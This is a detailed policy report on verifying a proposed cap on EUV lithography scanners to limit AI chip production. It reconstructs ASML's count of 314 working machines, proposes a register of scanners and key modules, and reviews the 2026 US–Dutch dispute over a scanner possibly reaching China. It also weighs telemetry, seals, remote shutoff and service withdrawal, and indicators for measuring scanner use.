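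Computing power would grow even faster, because each year's new chips would do more with the same electricity. If efficiency keeps improving by 40 per cent a year, adding 12 gigawatts of new chips a year would keep the stock at 60 gigawatts but still roughly triple its computing power in five years. Adding 30 gigawatts a year would multiply the stock's computing power by between seven and eight.

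## Counting the world's EUV scanners

The estimate of 90 gigawatts a year depends on a count of 314 working scanners, which comes from ASML. In spring 2026 the company compiled a briefing document for Washington to show that China had none of its EUV scanners, after the US commerce secretary raised concerns that one might have reached the country. Bloomberg reporters Hawkins and Leonard published the document's totals that June in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*: 314 EUV scanners in operation worldwide, 26 decommissioned, and none in China.

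Other outlets, such as TechSpot in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), took the figures from Bloomberg, so their reports don't independently confirm them. Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates* adds that the document lists the machines by location, but Bloomberg published only the totals. ASML wrote the document to clear itself of suspicion, which is a reason to check its totals. Outsiders can do this by adding up the deliveries ASML has reported over the years.

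### Rebuilding the count from deliveries

ASML shipped the first EUV scanner to a customer in 2010 and five more in 2011, according to its *Statutory Annual Report 2011*. These six were NXE:3100s, a pre-production model on which chipmakers learned to use EUV. Silicon Semiconductor (2012) still reported six in the autumn of 2012. ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality* gives 26 shipments for 2019. The running totals for 2021 and 2022 come from the paper by Maas and colleagues, and the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*. For 2026, the table spreads ASML's expected 65 low-NA scanners evenly over the year and adds the three High-NA sales of the first half.

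| Period | EUV scanners | Basis | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | shipped | 1 |
| 2011 | 5 | shipped | 6 |
| 2012 | 0 | shipped | 6 |
| 2013–2021 | 121, including 26 in 2019 | shipped | 127 |
| 2022 | 54 | shipped | 181 |
| 2023 | 42 | shipped | 223 |
| 2024 | 44 | booked as sales | 267 |
| 2025 | 48 | booked as sales | 315 |
| January–March 2026 | about 18 | estimate | about 333 |
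| April–June 2026 | about 17 | estimate | about 350 |
| July–December 2026 | about 33 (low-NA only) | estimate | about 383 |

ASML's document accounts for 340 scanners in all. ASML wrote it between April and June 2026, when the running total rose from about 333 to about 350, so the two counts agree well. The match is partly luck, because the running total contains some errors that raise it and others that lower it.

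One error comes from the difference between shipping a scanner and booking its sale. In 2023 ASML shipped 42 EUV scanners but booked sales of 53, so at least 11 of the 53 had shipped in an earlier year. ASML then often shipped machines before it had finished testing them, and it could not book those sales until the customer had tested and accepted the machines in the fab. Adding the 53 to the 181 shipped by the end of 2022 would therefore count at least 11 machines twice. The table has to use booked sales for 2024 and 2025, so its total could be several machines too high or too low.

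High-NA scanners show the same gap on a small scale. ASML booked two sales in 2024, four in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, nine in total. But in September 2026, ten were running at four customers and ASML was shipping or installing three more, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*.

The early models are a larger uncertainty. ASML's 2019 count of EUV scanners in the field covered only the NXE:3400, its main production line at the time. If the totals of 127 and 181 also start with that line, they leave out the six NXE:3100s and their successor, the NXE:3300B. According to Silicon Semiconductor, ASML planned to ship up to 11 NXE:3300Bs in 2013, and customers had committed to buying four more for 2014. The totals could therefore omit 20 or more machines. Some research machines are even older. The product roadmap in Stoeldraijer,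 Ockwell and Wagner (2009) begins with an "alpha demo tool" from 2006, which processed five wafers an hour.

Scanners in crates or under assembly cause an error in the other direction. The running total includes them because they have left ASML, but they are neither operating nor decommissioned. Installation takes months, so at any time roughly 17 machines, about three months' deliveries, could be missing from ASML's 340.

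Given both uncertainties, the deliveries imply that ASML's document should account for between 315 and 370 scanners. The figure of 340 is in the middle of that range, but it could be off by 30 machines, or 9 per cent, without contradicting ASML's published accounts. By Patel's estimate, 30 scanners could make nearly 9 gigawatts of AI chips a year, almost a third of what the world may add in 2026. A list of individual machines would be needed to show that none is missing, because published totals can only show that ASML's count is plausible.

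### Who has them

Chipmakers rarely publish how many EUV scanners they own, since rivals could use the number to estimate their capacity. The countries that have scanners are known, as are some of the owners. The table lists them with each country's share of the ASML machines of all types sold in 2025, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

| Country | EUV users include | Share of all ASML machines sold in 2025, by number |
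|---|---|---|
| China | none | 33% |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK hynix | 25% |
| Taiwan | TSMC | 22% |
| United States | Intel | 12% |
| Japan, Belgium and others | Rapidus, imec | 8% |

The shares are a poor guide to where EUV scanners are, as the row for China shows, but they do suggest that South Korea and Taiwan hold most of them. SK hynix has ordered about 40 machines, an eighth of the number in operation, so any breakdown by company will soon be out of date.

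Some of the newest machines are easier to locate. Intel's High-NA production is in Oregon, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). TrendForce reports that SK hynix installed a High-NA scanner at a DRAM fab in September 2025, and that Samsung received its first late that year and expected a second in the first half of 2026. Imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip processes with the industry, has since obtained one too. In Japan, the young chipmaker Rapidus has installed the country's first NXE:3800E, ASML's current low-NA model, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #ASML*.

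The best available guide to how EUV scanners are split between logic and memory is chipmakers' spending on ASML machines of all types. From 2023 to 2025, logic makers spent about €45 billion and memory makers about €23 billion. If EUV scanners followed the same two-to-one ratio, about 210 of the 314 would print logic chips and 105 would print memory. Logic's real share is probably higher, because memory makers began using EUV in volume later. But memory makers are catching up, and they accounted for almost half of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026.

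More is known about the scanners' ages than their models. Of the roughly 350 delivered by mid-2026, ASML shipped 127 before 2022 and sold about as many from 2024 onwards. High-NA machines make up about 3 per cent of those in operation. Age is an imperfect guide to speed because ASML also sells field upgrades, and it carried out "a significant number" of them on NXE:3800E scanners in 2025.

### What a register entry should hold

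A register would replace these estimates with one entry per machine. Each entry needs the machine's permanent serial number, owner, model, upgrades since delivery, fab, and position on the fab floor. It also needs the machine's current status and the date of each change in status, from shipment through installation and acceptance to decommissioning. Recording whether the fab makes logic chips, makes memory chips, or does research would help the parties judge what a cap would cost.

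Each scanner should be registered while it is still in ASML's factory. A low-NA scanner travels in dozens of containers, and the first High-NA machine began leaving ASML as separate modules at the end of 2023, according to *EUV orders jump at ASML* (2024). If scanners were registered only after customers accepted them, a scanner could spend months in crates without an entry. Registering scanners at the factory would also cover the machines that ASML keeps for its own development work, which may or may not be among the 314.

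A scanner's serial number is little help in tracking it once someone has taken the machine apart, so the register should also list the modules that a hidden scanner would need and that few companies can make. A short list would be enough, because most of a scanner's 100,000 parts are ordinary industrial components that would be pointless to register.

| Module | Reason to register it |
|---|---|
| Main frame and vacuum chamber | Too large to move discreetly, so its number can stand for the whole machine |
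| Mirrors that shape the beam and project the pattern | Only Zeiss makes them |
| Carbon dioxide laser | Trumpf builds it for ASML, and the light source cannot work without it |
| Tin droplet generator and source vessel | They come from Cymer, which ASML owns |
| Collector mirror | It wears out, so every working scanner needs a regular supply |
| Mask stage and wafer stages | A copy would have to match their speed and accuracy |

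The list could probably omit the wafer handler, a set of robot arms that carries wafers in and out of the vacuum, since other chipmaking machines use similar robots.

The collector may be the most useful part of the scanner to track. Tin gradually spoils its surface, and the owner has to replace it about once a year, according to Silicon Canals. The 314 working scanners would use up roughly 300 collectors a year. If ASML supplied a new collector only in exchange for an old one, and recorded which scanner each old one came from, nobody could build up a stock for an undeclared scanner without leaving a gap in the records.

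### Retired machines, resale and spare parts

The 26 decommissioned scanners are the least documented part of ASML's count. Bloomberg's account does not give their models or current locations. Many are probably early machines, because ASML had planned or delivered about 21 scanners of the first two models by 2014, and newer ones are too valuable to scrap during a shortage. By autumn 2012 the six NXE:3100s had exposed about 23,000 wafers in total, as many as a modern scanner working at Patel's rate would expose in two weeks. As complete machines, these early scanners could add little to the world's chip output, but their mirrors, lasers and stages could still help someone study or repair an EUV scanner.

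ASML reported in 2019 that almost every lithography machine it had ever shipped was still in use. When a leading chipmaker replaces an old model, ASML refurbishes it for a fab that makes simpler chips, such as motion sensors. ASML reports selling 12 used machines of all types in the first quarter of 2026 and 5 in the second, without separating out EUV. A second-hand market for EUV scanners may also develop as the first production models age. Under a cap, a resold scanner should keep its serial number and history, and the sale should need the same approval as a new delivery.

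Parts also move between machines. ASML reuses about 90 per cent of the parts that return from customers and its own factories, so a module from a retired scanner may end up in a working one on another continent. A register would therefore contain many legitimate transfers, and inspectors who found an unfamiliar serial number would need to check the part's history before suspecting cheating.

Old parts have already reached people who were not meant to have them. According to Silicon Canals, the Shenzhen team that built a Chinese EUV prototype used components from older ASML machines bought second-hand. US officials told Bloomberg that ASML had sent China components that could be used in EUV scanners, which ASML denies. Counting complete scanners would not resolve this dispute, because all 340 could be where they should be while spare parts went elsewhere.

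Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a broken AI chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The same rule would suit scanners with one change. Destroying a whole machine would waste parts that could keep others running, so the owner could instead return the registered modules to ASML, which would either list them as spares or destroy them in front of inspectors. The scanner's entry would close only when every registered module had a new entry or a certificate of destruction.

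### How far the count can be trusted

ASML almost certainly knows how many EUV scanners it has built and who bought them, because it has made only a few hundred in sixteen years and its engineers install and service them. ASML's CEO, Fouquet, repeated in a December 2026 interview that the company knows where every EUV scanner is and how it is running, according to *ASML CEO富凯* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article still gave the total as 314, although ASML had probably delivered nearly 30 more since June.

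ASML can account for all of its own EUV scanners, but the governments that would sign an agreement cannot yet. The US commerce secretary had access to ASML's senior leaders and still doubted what they said, so a total from the manufacturer may not satisfy a suspicious government. China would have even less reason to rely on a Dutch company's word about scanners in Taiwan or the United States.

Inspectors could also check the count against records that do not come from ASML. Zeiss knows how many sets of mirrors it has delivered, and Trumpf knows how many lasers. Once inspectors subtract the spares, both numbers should match the number of scanners. Dutch customs, which would lead any investigation into illegal exports, could compare its own files with ASML's list of shipments. Chipmakers have purchase contracts and insurance papers for machines this expensive. To go unnoticed, a false entry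 would have to agree with all of these records, which belong to companies and authorities in several countries.

Inspectors would then have to see the machines. If four teams each checked two scanners a day, they could read the serial numbers of all 314 in about forty working days, not counting travel. Finding the 26 retired machines could take longer, since some may now exist only as parts in other scanners.

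## Verifying that registered scanners stay where they were declared

An inspector who reads a scanner's serial number learns only where the machine was that day, so the parties also need a way to know that nobody has moved it between visits. The scanners' size and their dependence on ASML's engineers both help. A 2026 dispute between the US government and ASML tested whether such evidence can convince a skeptical government.

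### What ties a scanner to its fab

Silicon Canals reports that a single delivery fills about 250 crates and travels on several Boeing 747 freighters. VerWey's figure of 40 containers may be the same load packed differently. The assembled machine weighs 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus, and takes months to install.

To move a scanner secretly, its owner would have to take it apart in one cleanroom, get dozens of loads past the fab's gates, and rebuild and recalibrate it in another. If that took six months, the owner would lose nearly 300,000 wafer passes at Patel's rate. The move is also slow enough that inspectors who learn of a suspicious stoppage within days can reach the fab before the machine has left.

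Telemetry could warn inspectors that a scanner may have been moved. According to TechSpot, ASML wrote in a briefing document it circulated in Washington that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across its EUV scanners. But scanners also lose connection because of power cuts, network faults and repairs. If each of the 314 working scanners did so once a year for an innocent reason, inspectors would receive about six alarms a week. They could resolve most of these by calling the fab and checking a camera, and visit only when a scanner stayed disconnected.

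Faked data would be a more serious problem than missing data. A live connection shows only that some computer is sending plausible readings, and a suspicious party would want proof that they come from a particular scanner in a particular building. Each scanner could sign its messages with a cryptographic key, held in a sealed device that shows damage if opened. Numbered seals between the main frame and the fab floor would show whether anyone had moved the scanner. Both measures use familiar technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has used seals and cameras for decades.

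Servicing provides another check, because an engineer who replaces a part can see that the machine is there. ASML has told American officials that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, under which the customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves. The parties should therefore not assume that ASML staff see every scanner every week.

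ASML also wrote in its document that customers "cannot remove, transport, or relocate EUV systems without ASML involvement", because the machines need specialised handling. This claim depends on customers lacking the necessary equipment and skill, but they can acquire both. A chipmaker whose staff have helped install dozens of scanners knows a good deal about how to take one apart.

### The dispute of 2026

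Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's senior leaders in a series of meetings that an EUV scanner might have reached China. TechSpot mentions a meeting in April, after which ASML prepared its document, while Silicon Canals dates the confrontation to June. Both dates could be right, since there were several meetings. But ASML must have faced the question well before Bloomberg broke the story around 19 June, because its document was already circulating by then.

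ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, had also discussed the subject in an interview about six weeks earlier, saying that every EUV scanner ASML has shipped is either with a customer the company monitors or has come back to ASML in pieces (Loizos, 2026, *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*). If so, ASML holds the 26 decommissioned machines, or what remains of them, and inspectors could start looking there.

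American officials made two allegations, and Lutnick's concerned a complete scanner. Other senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence ASML had sent China components and transport equipment for EUV scanners. They refused to show the evidence, citing its sensitivity, and did not claim to have proof that a whole machine was in China. Silicon Canals says officials narrowed the charge later, but TechSpot and Loizos both took the two allegations from Bloomberg's first report, so officials may have held the narrower position from the start.

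ASML argues that nobody can move a scanner without its help, partly because the work needs special handling. If the lifting and transport equipment had reached China, this argument would be weaker, even if every scanner were still in place. A register could close this gap by listing that equipment along with the scanners.

ASML denied both allegations. In *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Shah, Dey and Peverieri quote its statement that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". This denial does not cover parts that EUV scanners share with older models, or anything that a supplier or dealer might have sold. Some industry experts who spoke to The Economist suspected that components had reached China by such routes. Others thought the dispute was really about ASML's sales of DUV equipment, most of which are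 legal.

Few people in the industry believed that a whole scanner had reached China. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some observers ridiculed the idea because each machine requires cargo planes, installation and servicing. US officials had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Yet people briefed on Lutnick's claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" but "not unfounded".

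Each side had interests that gave the other a reason for doubt. ASML expected about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from permitted sales to China, and The Next Web argues that risking ASML's export licence for one Chinese customer would have been close to corporate suicide. This makes a deliberate sale unlikely, but it would also have given ASML a strong motive to play down an accidental leak. Lutnick's department had agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for EUV scanners. No public evidence connects that investment to the accusation, but some European officials and executives told The Economist that they feared Washington was pressing ASML to move more of its business to the United States.

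The Dutch government sided with ASML. On 19 June Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade, called the checks on exports of sensitive technology extremely robust, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026). Within days he went to Washington to make the same case to Lutnick and members of Congress. On 2 July he told The Economist that his government was not investigating the allegation but would if there were something to investigate.

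Neither government appears to have published findings since then, and the dispute has shifted to American legislation. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would give allied governments 150 days to match US export controls on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill seemed to irritate Sjoerdsma more than anything else during his June visit. In December he dropped out of a royal state visit to Qatar to fly to Washington to try to stop the bill, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma met spoed naar VS om ASML-exportbeperking* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) calls the trip a last-minute effort.

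### What could have settled it

The Netherlands is a US military ally, and during Sjoerdsma's June visit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries in the AI supply chain. Even so, the US government was not convinced by ASML's records, which it could not check itself.

Bloomberg observed that ASML had been left to prove a negative. Nobody can search all of China for a scanner, but the parties to an agreement could show that every scanner ASML has ever built is outside China, because there is a finite number to check. The table lists the forms the accusation could have taken and the evidence that would test each one.

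| Possible breach | Evidence that would test it | Who held it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's scanner went to China | Telemetry, seals, and a visit to every scanner on the list | ASML had the telemetry; nobody had fitted seals for this purpose or made the visits |
| ASML built a scanner that it left off the list | Numbers of mirror sets and lasers delivered, minus spares | Zeiss and Trumpf |
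| ASML shipped EUV components or transport equipment | Export licences, customs files and serial numbers on modules | ASML and the Dutch authorities |
| A supplier or dealer shipped components | Sales records and a shared ledger of spare parts | Many companies in several countries |

Inspectors with access to the fabs could have ruled out the first breach within a few months, and comparing suppliers' figures could have shown that the second was very unlikely. The US government could have asked for both checks without revealing its intelligence. Checking for the third breach would have required the Dutch to open their files. They should have many such files, since the foreign ministry told Shah and colleagues that all equipment, components and technology explicitly covered by its rules need an export licence.

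Components from suppliers or dealers are the hardest to rule out. Inspectors can use a serial number to trace a suspicious part to its last registered owner, but only after they find it, and for that they need the accuser to tell them where to look.

An agreement therefore also needs rules for handling accusations. A government that suspects a breach should be able to give a location or a shipping record to an inspectorate in confidence, and the inspectorate should be able to visit the site without revealing the source. This does not always work. In 2008 the IAEA had documents from member states about suspected weapons research in Iran, but was not free to give Iran copies of much of the material, and Iran dismissed it as fabricated. A deadline might help. If an accuser neither shared its evidence nor requested an inspection within, say, 60 days, the other parties could treat the case as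 closed.

Hardware checks also miss the knowledge and files that people take with them. In 2018 an American court found that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets, a theft that even a perfect record of scanner locations would not have prevented.

### Reports of a remote off switch

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. Its unnamed sources said that American officials had raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut the machines down remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

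The switch's existence is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. ASML's 2026 document supports only part of the account, because it describes detecting a lost connection but does not mention sending a command. Bloomberg's sources did not explain how the shutdown works, whether a skilled engineer could reverse it, or whether it damages the machine.

The value of a remote shutoff to an agreement would depend on its design. If a scanner stops only when ASML sends a command, an owner who expects the command can disconnect the machine first. A scanner that needs regular permission to keep running would stop soon after anyone disconnected it. This second design would do more than any seal to keep scanners at their declared sites, because an owner who moved one would have to reconnect it before it could print anything, and reconnecting would reveal the move.

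But whoever issued the permissions could halt nearly all leading-edge chip production outside China. Taiwan and South Korea would be very unlikely to give a foreign company or an international body that power over their largest industry, and the system would be an obvious target for hackers. At Patel's rate, mistakenly shutting down all 314 scanners for a day would prevent about 500,000 wafer passes, enough for a quarter of a gigawatt of AI chips. An agreement could work without such a switch, because the parties already have a slower means of pressure.

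### What happens when ASML stops servicing a scanner

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader would find the company's fabs inoperable because they depend constantly on foreign suppliers for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. Sources told Bloomberg in 2024 that EUV scanners would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts.

It is less clear how soon losing ASML's support would affect a chipmaker's EUV scanners, and no chipmaker is known to have run them for long without it. Each scanner's collector mirror is replaced every year, which gives a rough idea of the pace. A chipmaker with 40 scanners needs three or four new collectors a month. If deliveries stopped and the company had no spares, about 10 scanners would be overdue for replacement collectors after three months, 20 after six months, and all 40 after a year.

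An overdue scanner would slow down before it stopped, because a fouled collector sends less light to the wafer. The chipmaker could keep some scanners running with parts from its stock of spares or from other scanners. But a single failed part that only ASML can supply or repair could stop a healthy machine within the first weeks. Output would probably decline unevenly over several months, with the best-prepared companies holding out longest.

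Withdrawing service works slowly, which is useful in a sanction. An accused government would have time to admit inspectors before its chip industry suffered lasting harm, and ASML could resume work if the accusation proved false. Remote disabling would be better suited to an invasion, when hours matter, than to a dispute over paperwork. Withdrawing service also needs no new technology, and legislators have already proposed a similar measure in the MATCH Act, which would restrict the servicing of DUV scanners in China.

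The same dependence limits what anyone could gain by stealing a scanner. Without new collectors, a stolen machine might run well for about a year. At Patel's rate, it could make enough chips in that year for about 0.3 gigawatts, around 1 per cent of what the world may add in 2026. A country that already had 40 scanners would risk losing service for all of them if it were caught using a stolen one.

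China has no EUV scanners, so the threat of losing service would not deter it. It might also want a scanner only to study, and that scanner would not need to run. In an interview republished by AIChief, Fouquet dismissed reports that engineers in China had reverse-engineered EUV scanners, saying they would first need to have one. By his reasoning, a single missing scanner could matter far more for the copies it made possible than for the chips it printed. Inspectors should therefore take the disappearance of an old or broken scanner as seriously as that of a new one.

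### ASML as the monitor

ASML knows more about the location and condition of EUV scanners than any government does. An international inspectorate would take years to build the same expertise, and might have to recruit from ASML. It is unclear how far the parties could rely on what the company told them.

ASML's interests mostly match those of the parties to the agreement on keeping scanners where they were declared. If a scanner disappeared, ASML would earn no service revenue from it and could lose its export licence, and the scanner might help a future competitor. Their interests diverge on the cap. If the parties limited deliveries to 48 a year, ASML would lose sales of about 37 of the 85 low-NA scanners it plans to make in 2027, worth some $6.7 billion at Tom's Hardware's price of $180 million each. It would also be reporting on its best customers, so it might be slow to report a minor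 irregularity. The parties could trust ASML's list of locations, with spot checks, more readily than its judgement of whether a customer had broken the rules.

Governments could also pressure ASML as the monitor. The Dutch government decides what ASML may export. American law already applies to the company because its products contain US technology, and members of Congress want to use that power more. In April the chairman of the House China committee urged the secretary of state to curb ASML's sales to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). The Economist notes that China has responded with regulations that allow it to punish foreign companies for complying with American export controls. If an ASML report cleared or accused one of these governments, at least one of the others would find it suspect.

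A better arrangement would use ASML as a source of data and leave the judgements to someone else. Each scanner could send its signed messages to ASML and the inspectorate at the same time, so that ASML could not delay or edit them. Inspectors from several countries could accompany ASML's engineers on a random sample of service visits. The Netherlands would also need a law requiring ASML to report and protecting it from punishment for doing so. Some risk would remain because ASML writes the software that produces the messages. The inspectorate would need permission to examine that software, and ASML would want strict limits on who saw it.

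Chipmakers would want to keep most telemetry from their rivals. Even ASML says it cannot see its customers' proprietary data, Bloomberg reported in 2024. But showing that a scanner has not moved requires very little information. A daily message could contain just the serial number, the time, and whether the connection and seals are intact, none of which reveals what the machine prints or how fast. Inspection visits would be more sensitive, because a scanner stands among other companies' equipment. Fabs could cover that equipment and lead inspectors along an agreed route.

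Using inspectors from China would also be difficult. Loizos reports that ASML keeps its staff in China away from EUV documents and training. The inspectors would need to recognise a registered module and read its number, which takes far less knowledge than repairing it, and ASML could train them on photographs and empty housings. But the Dutch and American governments would have to accept Chinese officials in rooms that ASML's Chinese employees may not enter.

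## Measuring how much a scanner is used

A scanner that never leaves its declared fab can still print twice as many wafers as its owner reports. An output cap would forbid this, and parties to any kind of cap might want to check a chipmaker's claims about its production. Inspectors would then need an estimate of wafer passes. The daily message that confirms a scanner's location does not provide one, and counting scanners gives only a rough estimate, because one machine could plausibly make anywhere from about 300,000 to over a million passes a year.

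Inspectors could use nine indicators.

| Indicator | What it mainly follows | Who supplies or records it | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure counter | Wafer passes | ASML's software | Test wafers, repeated exposures, tampering |
| Laser pulses | Light sent to the wafers | Trumpf and ASML | Dose, energy per pulse |
| Tin | Hours the light source runs | Metal refiners | Droplet size and rate |
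| Hydrogen | Hours the light source runs | Industrial gas companies | Flow settings, other uses in the fab |
| Electricity | Running hours and light output | Power company, fab's own meters | Efficiency upgrades, power-saving modes |
| Collector mirrors | Laser pulses | ASML | Better protection, cleaning, refurbishment |
| Pellicles | Light falling on the masks | Mitsui Chemicals and others; TSMC makes its own | Film material, fabs working without them |
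| Masks | Number of chip designs and layers | Chipmakers and specialised mask makers | Damage, design changes |
| Photoresist | Wafers coated | A few chemical companies, mostly Japanese | Amount per wafer, waste, stockpiles |

### Counting exposures and laser pulses

The scanner's own exposure counter is the most direct record of use. Some of these counts evidently reach ASML, which reported that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA scanners by the end of 2025. The count includes test wafers and wafers that a fab strips and exposes again after a mistake. An output cap could include those exposures, but anyone checking declared chip production would have to subtract them.

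A bigger problem is that the counter depends on ASML's software running on the owner's premises. The inspectorate could fit its own sealed counter to the port where wafers enter the scanner. This counter would undercount only if the scanner exposed a wafer twice before releasing it.

The laser could provide a separate count. It usually stands in the sub-fab, the floor below the cleanroom, according to Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, so inspectors could read a meter there without approaching the scanner. They would then have to convert pulses into passes. ASML's *Our business strategy* puts the throughput of a 250-watt light source at 125 wafers an hour. Such a source fires 50,000 pulses a second of about 5 millijoules each, according to *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021). If the laser fires for 60 per cent of the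 time, which Fomenkov and colleagues treat as typical, then:

pulses per pass = (3,600 ÷ 125) seconds × 0.6 × 50,000 ≈ 860,000

This figure assumes a dose of about 20 millijoules per square centimetre. At 60 millijoules, each pass takes three times as many pulses. Doubling the source's energy per pulse halves the number needed. An owner could exploit this by overstating the dose. If a fab declared 60 millijoules but used 40, it could make three passes for every two it reported, and the pulse count would still match its report. Doses also change for legitimate reasons. After 2019, TSMC doubled the number of wafers each scanner processes per day, partly by adjusting dose and photoresist, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*.

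Inspectors could avoid the problem by counting bursts of pulses. The light source switches on for each field that the scanner prints and off while the wafer moves to the next. In the tests that *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) describes, a wafer had 96 fields, so 96 bursts would mean one pass through the scanner, whatever the dose. But the number of fields depends on the size of the chips, and High-NA scanners print fields half as large, so a wafer needs about twice as many. Inspectors would therefore have to know the layout of each product, which chipmakers would rather keep secret.

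### Tin and hydrogen

A scanner's use of tin is easy to calculate. Fomenkov gives a droplet diameter of 27 micrometres and a rate of 50,000 a second. Liquid tin weighs about 7 grams per cubic centimetre, so:

droplet mass = π/6 × (27 micrometres)³ × 7 g/cm³ ≈ 72 nanograms

tin per day = 50,000 × 72 nanograms × 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.31 kilograms

ASML's latest commercial sources use 60,000 tin droplets a second. The 1,000-watt source it demonstrated in 2025 used 100,000, and Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept* reports that no obstacles remain to turning it into a product. Fomenkov and colleagues give a typical droplet diameter of 20 to 30 micrometres. The table shows the kilograms of tin used per day for each combination of droplet rate and diameter.

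| Droplet diameter | 50,000 a second | 60,000 a second | 100,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 micrometres | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 27 micrometres | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 30 micrometres | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

A droplet's mass grows with the cube of its diameter, so droplets 10 per cent wider contain 33 per cent more tin. Inspectors could avoid this problem by weighing the tin that goes into the machine. Operators can now add tin as solid bars while the source stays under vacuum, according to EUV Litho, which organises workshops on the technology.

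Even knowing the exact weight of tin a scanner used would reveal little about how many wafer passes it made, because the tin droplets fall in a constant stream whether or not the laser fires at them. A scanner that prints 40 wafers an hour uses as much tin as one that prints 75, if both sources run all day. Tin use can still set an upper limit on wafer passes, since the laser cannot fire more useful pulses than there are droplets. It can also show that a scanner ran when its owner had declared it idle.

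Tracking tin through its suppliers would not work because scanners use too little of it. At 0.31 kilograms a day each, all 314 working scanners would use about 36 tonnes a year, while the world uses hundreds of thousands of tonnes for solder, cans and other products.

Hydrogen has similar limits. It keeps tin off the collector and carries away heat, so fresh gas flows through the vessel at a high rate while the source runs, and consumption mostly follows running hours. Engineers may also change the flow when they raise the source's power. Fabs use hydrogen in other machines too, so inspectors would need a meter on each scanner's supply line.

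### Electricity

A meter on a scanner's power supply is cheap, and its readings are hard to falsify for long, but the energy needed per wafer keeps falling. ASML says energy use per wafer pass has dropped by 57 per cent since 2018, and it aims for a further 30 to 40 per cent over the next five to ten years. An inspector who used the 2018 figure to estimate a current scanner's output would count only 43 of every 100 passes.

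Chipmakers also reduce their scanners' electricity use themselves. TSMC cut the power consumption of its EUV scanners by 24 per cent, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. In September 2025 TSMC began introducing another programme, which it expects to cut a scanner's yearly electricity use by 8 per cent. TrendForce reports that the programme links power controls to the fab's automation system, and repeats a suggestion that scanners may draw less power when no wafers are waiting. If so, electricity use would follow production more closely, but inspectors would have to measure how the two are related again after every such change.

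### Parts that wear out

Collector mirrors are an attractive indicator of use because ASML supplies them and each one loses reflectivity as pulses accumulate. But ASML has steadily reduced that loss. The next table uses Fomenkov's figures for three generations of scanner and assumes owners replace a collector when it has lost 15 per cent of its reflectivity. The last column assumes the same pulse rate for all three.

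| Model | Source power | Loss per billion pulses | Pulses before replacement | Light produced per collector (NXE:3300B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 watts | 0.6% | 25 billion | 1 |
| NXE:3350B | 125 watts | 0.4% | 38 billion | 2.3 |
| NXE:3400B | 250 watts | 0.15% | 100 billion | 12.5 |

At a constant dose, a collector on the NXE:3400B therefore lasts for about twelve times as many wafer passes as one on the NXE:3300B. An inspector who assumed the older collector's lifetime would fail to count more than 90 per cent of the newer machine's output.

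Collector lifetimes have probably improved again since 2019. At 860,000 pulses per pass, the 2019 lifetime of 100 billion pulses allows about 116,000 passes, or ten weeks of use at the rate Patel assumes. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) likewise describes lifetimes of a few months under heavy use. Silicon Canals says, without giving a source, that owners now replace collectors only about once a year. If so, a busy scanner makes around 590,000 passes per collector, and an inspector relying on the 2019 lifetime would count only a fifth of them.

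Owners also choose when to replace a collector. Replacement took 120 hours on the NXE:3300B but takes less than eight on the NXE:3400C, so owners have less reason to keep using a dim mirror. ASML can clean and refurbish used collectors, and a refurbished one may wear differently from a new one. Collector records are therefore a poor measure of a declared scanner's output.

The running time of the nozzle assembly that produces the tin droplets has risen even faster, from 80 hours in 2013 to 1,500 a few years later, according to EUV Litho. EUV Litho then expected it to reach 4,000 hours within another year.

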